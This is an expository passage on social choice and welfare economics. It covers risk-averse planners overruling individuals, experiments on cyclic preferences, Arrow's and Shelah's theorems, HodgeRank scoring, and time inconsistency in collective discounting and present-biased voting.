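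A government that has to act must fill the remaining gaps in the social ranking, but doing so means giving up another desirable property. In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) considers people who satisfy the expected utility axioms except completeness. He asks for a social ranking that is complete, satisfies independence, treats options as equal when everyone does, and compares any two options using only people's attitudes to those two. The only ranking that meets these conditions treats every option as equally good. He suggests using two rankings in turn. The planner first follows a coherent but incomplete ranking and, where it gives no answer, uses a complete one that judges each option by its least favourable evaluation. This second ranking violates independence.

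### How caution becomes aversion to inequality

Suppose the planner copies the preferences of someone whose utility equals her income and who weights a probability p of the better outcome as p². The planner treats a society of two people with incomes of 10 and 0 as an even chance of 10 or nothing, which scores ¼ × 10 = 2.5. A society in which both have 4 scores 4. The planner therefore prefers the equal society, although its average income is 4 rather than 5. The person whose preferences are copied may have no opinion about inequality, but the planner turns her dislike of risking poverty into a dislike of some people being poor.

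An example from McCarthy and colleagues shows that the Allais pattern also carries over. In a society of four, the planner can give Ann and Bob 1 each, or give Ann 5 and Bob nothing. If the other two people each have 1, the equal option scores 1 and the unequal one 0.81. If the other two have nothing, the equal option scores 0.25 and the unequal one 0.31, so the planner now prefers to give Ann 5. The planner's preference therefore depends on how much two people have, even though the choice doesn't affect them. An egalitarian could defend this, because perfect equality is possible only in the first case.

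A more cautious planner gives more weight to the worse off. If r(p) is zero unless the better outcome is certain, the planner considers only the worst-off person, as Rawls recommended. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the three axioms are compatible with any transitive ranking of riskless distributions, provided the ranking does not depend on who occupies which position. Whether the planner is utilitarian or egalitarian therefore depends on the copied attitude to risk, not on the axioms.

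A planner who copied real people's attitudes to risk might therefore make odd choices. The weightings that best fit people's choices give extra weight to bad outcomes, but also to small chances of the best ones, as when people buy lottery tickets. In a large enough population, a planner with such a weighting would approve of taking money from the well off to give to the even better off. Hardly anyone favours that policy, so people's attitudes to risk and to inequality may not be as closely related as the lottery version assumes.

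### Overruling someone when nobody objects

Now suppose Ann can have a guaranteed income of 3 or a gamble with equal chances of 10 and nothing. With the p² weighting, the gamble is worth only 2.5 to her, so she prefers the guarantee. Bob gets 10 either way and does not mind which option she gets. By the Pareto principle, Ann should get the guarantee.

The planner prefers the gamble. With the guarantee, the pooled prospect is an even chance of 3 or 10, which scores 3 + ¼ × 7 = 4.75. With the gamble, it is a three-quarters chance of 10, which scores (¾)² × 10 = 5.625. The planner therefore imposes the gamble on Ann, although she prefers the guarantee and nobody else objects to her having it.

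Moving from the guarantee to the gamble lowers the chance of getting at least 3 and raises the chance of getting 10.

| Effect of the gamble | For Ann | For the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 3 | Falls from 1 to ½, costing 2.25 | Falls from 1 to ¾, costing 1.31 |
| Chance of 10 | Rises from 0 to ½, adding 1.75 | Rises from ½ to ¾, adding 2.19 |
| Net change in score | −0.5 | +0.875 |

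Ann values her guarantee largely because it is certain. Once the planner mixes her prospect with Bob's, that certainty is gone, because even with Ann's guarantee the ticket's holder could get either 3 or 10. Bob's 10 plays the same role as the shared 89 per cent chance in the Allais choices.

The problem persists in large societies. Ann would take any guarantee above 2.5 over the gamble. But if she is one of a million people and everyone else has 10, the planner will respect that choice only if the guarantee is worth at least about 5, the gamble's average value. Her prospect is such a small part of the planner's lottery that the planner is practically neutral about her personal risks.

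No choice of weighting avoids this. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, if their three axioms hold for populations of every size, violating independence also violates a corresponding version of the Pareto principle. The only exception is a technical one involving probabilities that are irrational numbers.

The same weighting also gives the planner a fault that Ann does not have. She never prefers one prospect to another that gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every level of income. The planner makes a similar mistake. Incomes of 1 and 5 score 2, as do incomes of 0 and 8, so the planner judges both better than incomes of 1.9 each, which score 1.9. But a coin toss between the two unequal societies, combined with the lottery over positions, gives equal chances of 0, 1, 5 and 8, which score only 1.75. The planner therefore chooses 1.9 each over the coin toss, despite judging either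 result of the toss to be better. McCarthy and colleagues show that, under fairly standard conditions, planners avoid this in populations of every size only if the person they copy maximises expected utility.

### Whether the person is at fault

The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that such caution is irrational. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that reasonable people can differ in how much weight they give to the worst that might happen, just as they differ in what they want. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she extends this to choices for other people. She argues that when we do not know how someone feels about risk, we should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would, to avoid exposing them to a risk they might reasonably refuse. Behind the veil, this rule gives extra weight to the worse off.

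Jacob Nebel replied in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that such a planner will sometimes go against the unanimous preferences of rational people and sometimes make a choice that guarantees a worse distribution. The gamble imposed on Ann and the rejected coin toss are simple cases of these two problems. Ann's case is especially awkward because Buchak favored caution to spare people risks they would refuse, and here the planner knows that Ann refuses the gamble.

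A defender of caution could reject the Pareto principle instead, but it is hard to see what would justify overruling Ann when her guarantee leaves Bob no worse off. Some other critics of the principle point out that people may agree on a policy only because their beliefs conflict, but that objection doesn't apply here because Ann and Bob agree about every probability.

The planner could instead give up Two-Stage Anonymity, score each person's prospect separately using that person's own level of caution, and add up the scores. Ann then gets her guarantee, because 3 + 10 is more than 2.5 + 10. But this planner dislikes fair lotteries. Giving Ann 10 for certain scores 10, while tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it scores 2.5 + 2.5 = 5.

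The fault seems more likely to lie in the pooling than in Ann. As with discounting in the sequence version, an attitude that is defensible within one life becomes objectionable when the planner applies it across many. Ann's caution is about what might happen to her, and she can reasonably give extra weight to the worst case. Only one of her possible outcomes will come true, whereas every position in the planner's lottery will be somebody's life.

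### How people choose behind a veil

These examples assume a particular weighting, but experiments can test what people choose. In experiments collected in *Choosing Justice* (1992), the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income. The groups could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average subject to either a minimum income or a limit on the gap between rich and poor. The experimenters then assigned each student to an income class at random and paid them accordingly. More than three quarters of the groups chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income.

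This choice lies between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, and none of the formulas above fits it very well. Someone who refused any risk of falling below the minimum, however small, would violate continuity, and so would a planner who copied her attitude to risk. But the students decided by discussing justice as a group, so the result may reflect their moral views as much as the self-interested attitudes to risk that the lottery planner copies.

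*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one dilemma, a hospital could take a patient off oxygen to save nine others. Some participants first considered what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the people affected. When they then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, they gave more utilitarian answers than participants who had skipped this step. The effect was in the same direction when the dilemma was whether to push a man in front of a trolley. This counts somewhat against Nardo's expectation that a planner who copied people would refuse to push, although a shift towards pushing need not produce a majority for it.

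The hospital dilemma cannot show whether people maximise expected utility behind the veil. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers a 90 per cent chance of survival to a 10 per cent chance, but so does someone who squares the chances and compares 0.81 with 0.01. An experiment would need choices like Ann's, between a guarantee for one person and a gamble with a higher average, to tell the two apart.

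## Majority votes and scores when people's preferences run in circles

Unlike an aggregative planner, who copies one person, a planner who counts votes relies on many people. A cycle in the result can therefore come from the voters' own preferences or from the counting, so it matters how often individuals have cyclic preferences.

### Evidence about individuals

In one of the earliest experiments, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose among three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time (*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, 1954). A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, and none had the opposite cycle.

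The students may have picked whichever partner was better in two of three respects. A is cleverer and richer than B, B is cleverer and better-looking than C, and C is better-looking and richer than A. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe individuals' preferences even approximately.

But each student answered each question only once, so a cycle could also come from wavering. Of the students, 39 preferred A to B, 57 preferred B to C, and 33 preferred C to A. If everyone had answered each question at random with those probabilities, about 19 students would have shown this cycle and about one the opposite cycle, which is very close to what May found.

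Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, dealt with this problem by asking the same people the same questions many times. His five gambles ran from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00, with each step adding 1/24 to the chance and taking 25 cents off the prize. The cards gave the prizes in figures but showed the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences between them hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better chance between gambles that were far apart.

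Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, picked the eight who seemed to choose in this way, and showed them each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student chose the first gamble over the second 75 per cent of the time, the second over the third 85 per cent, the third over the fourth 80 per cent, and the fourth over the fifth 85 per cent, but he chose the first over the fifth only 15 per cent of the time. For five of the eight students, Tversky could reject the hypothesis that their majority choices formed a consistent ranking.

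In a second experiment, 15 students selected from 36 chose between college applicants who differed in intellect, emotional stability and social skill. About 31 per cent of the triples of applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20 per cent Tversky would have expected from consistent but wavering students. None of the students had noticed their cycles, and some flatly denied that cycles were possible and asked to see the records.

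Tversky selected people and options likely to produce cycles, so his results do not show how common cycles are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, also doubt that he found any. They describe a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places. Two thirds of the time she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She always picks whichever place is closer to where she has just taught. Because she teaches in a different building each day, her preferences change from day to day, though they are consistent at every moment.

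A better test uses the fact that a consistent ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If someone always has some consistent ranking, even one that changes from day to day, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2,

where P is how often she makes each choice. The adviser's total is exactly 2. Someone who made the first two choices 90 per cent of the time and the third 30 per cent of the time would fail, with a total of 2.1, even though he looks more consistent than she does.

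The total for the first, fourth and fifth gambles is 2.15 for the student described above. With 20 repetitions of each pair, this is only about one standard error above the limit. Another of Tversky's students reached 2.35, which is harder to attribute to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others, and concluded that violations were no more frequent than chance would produce.

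Passing this test does not prove that someone is consistent. A person who had the cycle two thirds of the time and the opposite cycle the rest of the time would pass without ever being consistent. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of three lotteries in which the first will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. They report that cycles can be the most common pattern with such lotteries, even after allowing for people who waver between consistent rankings.

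Some people probably have stable cyclic preferences when options differ in several respects, but there is little evidence that such cycles are common in other cases. Wavering preferences also matter to a planner, because a vote records what people preferred on the day they voted.

### Two sources of a cyclic majority

The simplest case of Condorcet's paradox has three equal groups of voters. One ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. Two thirds of the voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though no individual voter's preferences do.

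Now suppose that every voter prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Every pairwise vote is unanimous, and the majority preference has the same cycle. If half the voters have the opposite cycle instead, every vote is a tie. To the planner, society then looks indifferent among all three options, although no voter is indifferent between any two.

If two thirds of people have the cycle and one third have its opposite, each vote splits two to one, as in Condorcet's example. A planner who sees only the totals cannot tell this society from Condorcet's. Each person's answers on every pair would distinguish them, but a survey that asks each person about only one pair doesn't collect those answers.

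In a real case, May's students preferred A to B by 39 to 23, B to C by 57 to 5, and C to A by 33 to 29. Without the 17 students whose own preferences formed a cycle, B beats A by 23 to 22 and C by 40 to 5, and A beats C by 29 to 16. That ranking is consistent, with B first, so the group's cycle came from just over a quarter of its members. They could cause it only because the others were closely divided between A and B. If everyone else had ranked A above B above C, C would have beaten A only if more than half the group had cyclic preferences.

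Cycles created by counting may also be fairly rare. If every ranking of three options is equally likely, a large electorate produces a cycle about 9 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from this assumption can make cycles much less likely. Cycles cannot occur if voters agree on how to arrange the options along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Preferences over tax rates may fit this pattern, and if so, the median voter's favourite rate wins. But this result assumes that each voter has a consistent ranking, so it does not apply to voters whose own preferences run in cycles.

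The theorems about voting rules concern every imaginable electorate. *Perspectives on Preference Aggregation* suggests that a property which fails in some imaginable electorate may still hold in most real ones.

### Arrow's theorem and Shelah's extension

Arrow asked whether any rule for turning individual rankings into a social one could meet five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of consistent individual rankings.
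- Ordering: the social ranking is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority rule fails only the ordering condition. The theorem assumes that individuals are consistent, so the faults it identifies come from the rule.

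*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) concludes that relaxing the ordering condition "offers little relief". For example, Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if society's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, the other conditions give power to an oligarchy. An oligarchy is a group whose members can together impose any preference they share and can each veto the opposite of their own.

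Shelah proved in *On the Arrow property* that letting society be inconsistent in the same way as its members does not prevent dictatorship. For example, if everyone politely takes the second-largest slice of cake, we might require only that society choose the second-best option on some ranking. The theorem covers any pattern of choice that does not single out particular options by name and does not allow every possible set of choices. If a rule depends only on what each person chooses from a menu, respects unanimous choices, and always keeps society within the same pattern as its members, one person must be a dictator.

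The theorem extends Arrow's result to people who are irrational in some regular way. When a population shares one kind of irrationality, a non-dictatorial rule will sometimes produce another kind. However, the proof requires at least seven options on the menu and seven off it, so it does not apply directly to cycles among three options.

Rules that consider people's choices from other menus have more freedom. In Sandroni (2014), *The Consistency of Social and Individual Choices*, one person normally decides for the group. Suppose that person, Ann, would pick A over B, A over C, and B over C, but B from all three. Bob would pick B over A, but A from all three. Both are inconsistent, since each picks an option from the full menu after rejecting it in a pair. Under Sandroni's rule, Ann decides unless her choice conflicts with one she made from a smaller menu and Bob's choice conflicts with none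 of those. Bob's own choices from smaller menus do not matter. When all three options are available, Ann's choice of B conflicts with her choice of A over B, but Bob's choice of A fits all her choices between pairs. Bob therefore decides, and the group always chooses as if it ranked A above B above C.

Here the group is more consistent than either member, the reverse of Condorcet's paradox. But the arrangement is hardly democratic, because Ann would decide everything if she were consistent.

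### Forcing the votes into a ranking

A planner who needs a ranking can also give each option a score and make the differences between scores match the majority margins as closely as possible. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed such a method, often called HodgeRank. If mᵢⱼ is the share of voters who prefer i to j minus the share who prefer j to i, the method chooses scores s that minimise

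Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ − mᵢⱼ)²,

where the sum covers every pair. When the same number of people have compared each pair, an option's score is the sum of its margins against the others divided by the number of options.

Suppose A beats B by 0.20 (60 per cent to 40), B beats C by 0.20, and C beats A by 0.05. A's score is (0.20 − 0.05)/3 = 0.05, B's is 0, and C's is −0.05.

| Comparison | Majority margin | Difference in scores | Remainder |
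|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B over C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| C over A | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.15 |

The scores rank A first and C last, although C beats A in the majority vote. The part of the vote that the scores don't explain is 0.15 on every pair, which is larger than any difference in score. By sum of squares, the cycle accounts for 82 per cent of the pattern in the votes and the ranking for 18 per cent. In a pure cycle, where all the margins are equal, every option scores zero and all three tie.

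Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the remainder along with the ranking, as a "certificate of reliability". If it is large, they say, no reasonable overall ranking exists. They allow that cycles may reflect real disagreement and not just noise. With many options, the method can also show where the ranking fails. The combined preferences of food lovers might run in circles among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and again among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them. A planner who publishes only the scores leaves out this information, as users of similar methods for rating AI systems' answers often do.

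For May's students, the method puts B first, A second and C last, even though A beat B by 39 to 23. Each of the 17 students with the cycle favours every partner once and rejects every partner once, which adds nothing to any score. The scores would be in the same proportions without these students, so the method removes the inherited cycle only by ignoring everyone who had it.

Another well-known method, Kemeny's, picks the ranking that goes against the fewest votes. For May's students, it overturns only C's four-vote win over A, so it puts A first. Both methods produce a consistent ranking but pick different winners, so whether A or B wins depends on the planner's method as much as on the students' preferences.

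The scores also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. A would beat B easily if C were not available, but B comes first when C is on the list. Anyone who wants B to win therefore has a reason to nominate C.

### Whether a society needs to be consistent

In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), the economist James Buchanan objected to looking for a social ranking at all. He argued that we expect a person to be consistent, but a society is not a person and has no preferences of its own. Voting lets people with different aims settle what to do, and a cycle in the results doesn't mean that anybody has reasoned badly. He even saw an advantage in shifting majorities, because the losers in one vote have a chance to win the next.

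The usual reply is that a cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. Suppose that majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that the winner of a first vote faces the remaining option in a second. A chairwoman who wants A holds the vote between B and C first. B wins, and then loses to A. She can get B or C the same way, by saving it for the second vote, so in effect she chooses the outcome alone even though each vote is fair.

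With four options, an agenda can leave everybody worse off. Suppose that three voters rank the options as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | D | C | B |
| Bob | B | A | D | C |
| Carol | C | B | A | D |

If the votes start with A against B, B wins, then C beats B, and D beats C. The group ends up with D, although all three voters prefer A. Carol could prevent this by voting for B against C, even though C is her favourite, because C will lose to D. But to foresee that, she has to know the agenda and how the others will vote.

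This answers Buchanan on his own terms, since the people who lose are individuals. It does not prove that a society must have a complete ranking, and a random or rotating agenda might be enough to stop a chairwoman from exploiting the cycle. But his objection does not excuse a cycle that a society inherits from its voters. If individual voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, they are themselves inconsistent, and a society that follows their preferences can pay repeatedly to end up where it started, like the candidate with the corrupt dean.

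### A planner who chooses at random

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) lets the planner choose at random instead of seeking a single social ranking. It applies a version of the Pareto principle to how often people choose each option. If everyone chooses A from a menu at least twice as often as B, the planner must do so too. More generally, if everyone's choice frequencies on a given menu satisfy a linear constraint, the planner's must also satisfy it.

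They assume that individuals and the planner may each change rankings from one choice to the next, but that every ranking they use is an expected-utility ranking. They prove that the planner then meets the condition only by using a weighted average of the individuals' choice frequencies, with the same weights on every menu. This amounts to picking a person at random and letting her decide.

With Condorcet's three groups and equal weights, the planner chooses each of the three options a third of the time. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey consider this fairer than always choosing one group's favourite. When only two options are available, the planner chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. These frequencies match those of the adviser who taught in three buildings. The planner's most frequent choices form a cycle, even though each choice follows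 one group's consistent ranking.

Averaging also determines which inconsistencies the planner inherits. If nobody's three frequencies add up to more than 2, the planner's don't either. But if everyone's total exceeds 2 for the same cycle, so does the planner's. Such people fall outside the theorem because they do not always have a consistent ranking, but the condition still applies to them. If everyone always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, the planner must do the same. If half of them have the opposite cycle, the condition allows the planner any frequency on each pair, including those of a consistent ranking.

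The condition can also lead to a bad result when everyone is consistent. Suppose that three towns each want a new hospital, and that each considers a site midway between them 90 per cent as good as its own and the other two towns' sites worthless. Given all four options, no town would choose the midway site, so the condition bars the planner from choosing it. The planner must instead draw one of the towns by lot, which, with equal weights, gives each a one-in-three chance of its favourite site. Every town would much prefer a guarantee of the midway site to this lottery, even though the rule that produced the lottery is based on unanimous agreement about choice frequencies.

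## Shared plans over time and the bias towards the present

A planner who adds up people's utilities avoids the cycles of majority voting. But the planner can still make a plan this year and prefer to break it next year, even if nobody would break a plan of their own.

### Two ways of discounting

Economists call discounting at a constant rate exponential discounting. Someone with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, values a stream of consumption c₀, c₁, c₂, … at

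u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …,

where u is her utility from one year's consumption. If she would wait a year for a larger reward starting today, she would also wait a year for it starting ten years from now, which is why she keeps to her plans.

The usual model of present bias, which the economist David Laibson made popular in the 1990s, multiplies everything after today by an extra factor β, also below 1:

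u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …].

Suppose a person has β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Offered 10 units of utility today or 12 tomorrow, she compares 10 with 8.4 and takes the 10. A week in advance, when β discounts both rewards, she compares 7 with 8.4 and plans to wait for the 12. When the day comes she takes the 10, like the worker who decides on Monday to save part of Friday's wages but spends it on payday.

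### How consistent people produce an inconsistent planner

Ann discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.9, and Bob with a factor of 0.5. A planner who weights them equally has to choose a budget for a park they both use.

| Years from now | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Planner's average | Average as a share of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
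| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

If the planner can provide 10 units of utility today or 13.7 next year, she chooses the 10, because 13.7 × 0.70 is only 9.6. If the choice is between 10 in one year and 13.7 in two years, she prefers to wait, because 13.7 × 0.53 is 7.3 and 10 × 0.70 is 7.0. If she averages again next year, she will prefer the immediate 10 and break her plan.

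Ann would wait in both cases, and Bob would wait in neither. The planner's answer changes because Bob's loss from waiting shrinks faster than Ann's gain when the choice is further away. When the choice starts today, Ann gains 2.33 from waiting and Bob loses 3.15. When it starts next year, Ann's gain is a tenth smaller, at 2.10, but Bob's loss has halved to 1.58. Bob has little influence on the planner's choices about the distant future because he hardly cares about it.

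Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that any planner who maximises a weighted sum of utilities is biased towards the present, provided that people have the same utility function u and at least two people with positive weight have different discount factors. The planner's discount factor for one more year of delay approaches that of the most patient person as the dates get further away. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the planner's weights on successive years are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. This is hyperbolic discounting, which researchers often use to describe impulsive individuals. An economist who fitted one discount function to the average behaviour of such a population would find a present bias that none of its members had.

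### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Adding up utilities is only one rule, and a planner might hope to do better with another, such as maximising the lowest utility. In the version published in 2015, also called *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv rule this out. Their theorem concerns people who share a single stream of consumption. Each person discounts exponentially, and each has a smooth utility function that rises with consumption. The planner has a smooth utility function of her own and must satisfy two conditions:

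- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one stream to another, so does the planner.
- Time consistency: the planner's ranking of two streams stays the same if both start a year later, after the same first year, and does not depend on years in which the streams are identical.

If people's discount factors all differ, the only planner who satisfies both conditions is a dictator, who copies one person's preferences and ignores everyone else's. Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible population, but this result holds even for a single population. The dictator may also differ in kind between populations, perhaps being the least patient member of one and the most patient member of another.

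The proof starts from a result of the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who showed in 1960 that a planner who is time-consistent in this sense must discount exponentially. Suppose she compromises between Ann and Bob with a factor of 0.7. Now take a budget that is the same every year, and consider adding £48 this year, removing £140 next year and adding £100 the year after. If these sums are small compared with the budget, the change is worth roughly

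48 − 140δ + 100δ²

to someone with discount factor δ. That comes to +3 for Ann and +3 for Bob, but −1 for the planner. Bob likes the money this year and Ann likes the money in two years' time, while the planner minds the loss in between more than either gain. She rejects a change that both of them want, which violates unanimity.

The same argument rules out any compromise. If the planner's discount factor is d and nobody in the population shares it, we can choose the three payments so that the change is worth (δ − d)² minus a tiny amount to someone with discount factor δ. This is positive for everyone in the population and negative for the planner. Her discount factor must therefore match someone's, and Jackson and Yariv use a similar construction to show that her utility function must be that person's too. The argument needs at least three dates, because with only two, the average discount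 factor would satisfy both conditions.

The conclusion is at least as strict when each person has a separate stream of consumption. According to Alcalá's *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016), Stéphane Zuber proved in 2011 that a planner can then combine unanimity with this kind of consistency only if everyone has the same discount rate.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters whose discount factors are 0, ½ and 1. Plan A is a level budget. Compared with A, Plan B adds 1 in the first year, takes away 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. Plan C adds 2, takes away 6 and adds 3 over the same years.

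| Voter's discount factor | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ½ | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Majorities prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. These plans differ in how much they provide at once, how much they provide in total and how they spread it out, so voters cannot agree on how to arrange them along a line. The voter in the middle therefore does not decide the outcome the way she does when people vote on a tax rate. If the possible plans are varied enough, cycles like this one arise whenever no majority shares the same discount factor.

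### People in the planner's role

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) studied how people choose for others by having 60 subjects in Los Angeles act as planners. Each subject made 38 choices about payments to groups of three. In every round, the computer paired subjects at random and paid each what their partner's choice gave to a random group member, so nobody could gain from their own decisions.

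The experimenters used tokens of three colours to represent three dates, because real delays would have let the subjects' own impatience affect their choices. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. Subjects in the main sessions saw only the resulting payoffs. Those in extra sessions, who saw the tokens and discount factors instead, chose in much the same way.

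In one pair of choices, the members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third member always got 80.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 at the first date | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 at the second date | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 at the second date | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 at the third date | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of the subjects chose 105 at the first date over a later 160, but switched to the 160 when both amounts were delayed by one date. Across all such pairs, three quarters of the subjects were present-biased and only one of the sixty was time-consistent. The others were future-biased or inconsistent in both directions. Just under a third of the subjects chose as if they cared only about the total, and most of the rest also gave some weight to equality.

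The experiment suggests that people who choose for a group do something close to adding up payoffs, and the inconsistency follows from that. It doesn't show that people are drawn to immediate rewards when they choose for others, because subjects in the main sessions were looking at payoffs rather than dates, and anyone who picked the larger total each time would count as present-biased.

### Groups that decide together

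Real groups can talk before they decide. In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (2013), Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon brought 60 people in Rennes to three sessions, four weeks apart. Individuals stated how much money at an earlier date they would value as much as €100 at a later one. Groups of five answered the same questions about €500, to be shared equally. Members saw one another's answers in four straw polls before a final vote, and the median vote became the group's decision.

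The sessions were spread over two months, so the experimenters could ask about the same two dates twice, once in advance and once when the earlier date had arrived. Groups gave consistent answers, while individuals on average did not. Groups were also more patient, asking for the full amount at the earlier date, with no discount for delay, in 81 per cent of their decisions, compared with 42 per cent for individuals.

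This result fits the theorem, though it looks encouraging for collective planning. A group that doesn't discount at all is automatically consistent, and these groups avoided discounting by following their patient members. For 78 per cent of the patient individuals, but none of the impatient ones, most of the final decisions matched their own preferences. The groups' apparently unanimous patience may therefore have hurt those who needed money sooner.

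Denant-Boèmont and colleagues also simulated a planner who averaged the individual answers and found it inconsistent, which they regard as support for Jackson and Yariv. However, the individual answers were already inconsistent, so the simulation cannot show that averaging was the cause. The only statistically significant reversal over time, for both individuals and the simulated planner, was towards more patience when the date arrived, the opposite of present bias. The experiment had only twelve groups, all made up of people willing to come back twice, so it mainly shows that discussion and voting can give a different result from averaging.

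### Planners who serve present-biased people

If people already share a present bias, averaging their preferences keeps that bias and adds more when their discount factors differ. If Ann and Bob both have β = 0.7, the planner's weights fall from 1, 0.70 and 0.53 to 1, 0.49 and 0.37.

In the lottery version, an aggregative planner inherits a person's present bias just as it inherits a cycle among pension schemes. Suppose a pension levy lowers everyone's utility by 10 in the year they pay it and raises it by 12 in old age, and that β = 0.7 and δ = 1, so all future utility is multiplied by 0.7. A levy that starts next year is worth 8.4 − 7 = 1.4, so the planner schedules it. When the year comes, the levy is worth 8.4 − 10 = −1.6, so the planner postpones it by a year. This repeats every year, so nobody ever pays the levy or gets the pension. In the sequence version, where discounting already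 favours earlier lives, the extra factor β would favour only the very start of the first life.

Someone who knows she will be tempted to spend her savings early can ask her bank to lock them away. In *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters*, Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv (2015) show how an elected government can undo this kind of commitment. Their model has three periods. In the first, voters decide how much of their wealth to lock up until the third. In the second, two candidates who care only about winning offer voters cash transfers. The government borrows to fund the transfers and repays the debt by taxing everyone in the third period.

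Suppose each voter has £100, β = 0.7, δ = 1 and logarithmic utility, which means that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. In the first period, a voter wants to spend £50 in each of the second and third periods, so she locks up £50 for the third. By the second period, she would rather spend about £59 and leave £41. She can't withdraw the locked money, but she can vote for a candidate who promises her £9 of borrowed money.

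Voters who expect this will lock up more at the start. If the law limits public debt to £20 a head, each voter locks up £70, gets £20 from the government on top of her remaining £30, and later repays the £20 from her locked savings. She still spends £50 in each period. But the larger sum in locked savings makes everyone want more debt in the second period, so the candidates always borrow up to the limit. Once the limit is above £50, voters cannot offset the borrowing even by locking up everything they have. If the limit is £59 or more, government borrowing gives them exactly the spending pattern they had tried to prevent.

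Each voter goes along with this because her own savings don't affect how much the government borrows. If she were borrowing from a private lender, she would realise that locking up more money now would only lead her to borrow more later. Bisin and colleagues point out that even a benevolent government would borrow in this way if it tried to satisfy people's current wishes and could not bind itself in advance.

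When taxes also waste resources, helping people to save can leave them worse off. Without locked savings, voters would overspend their own money in the second period, but they would not demand public debt, and no resources would be wasted through the taxes to repay it. Under fairly mild conditions, they would be better off in every period than with locked savings. Bisin and colleagues treat this as a new argument for constitutional rules that require balanced budgets.

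The argument is plausible but rests on a simple model in which voters are identical, foresee their own present bias and never face an emergency. A strict balanced-budget rule would stop a government from borrowing in a recession or a war. Large public debts are not in themselves evidence of present bias, since other models explain them with voters whose preferences are consistent over time. For example, a party that expects to lose the next election may borrow heavily to limit what its successor can spend.

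*Collective Self-Control* (Lizzeri and Yariv, 2017) asks which decisions present-biased voters should make together. A society might vote on how much people must lock away, on when they may spend, on both, or on neither. Welfare is highest when voters decide either everything or nothing collectively. An earlier version of the paper adds that which of these is better depends on how present bias is distributed in the population. Voting only on spending is particularly bad because nobody then commits to anything, probably because someone who pays to lock up her savings gains little if the majority will decide when she spends them.

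### Ways to keep a plan

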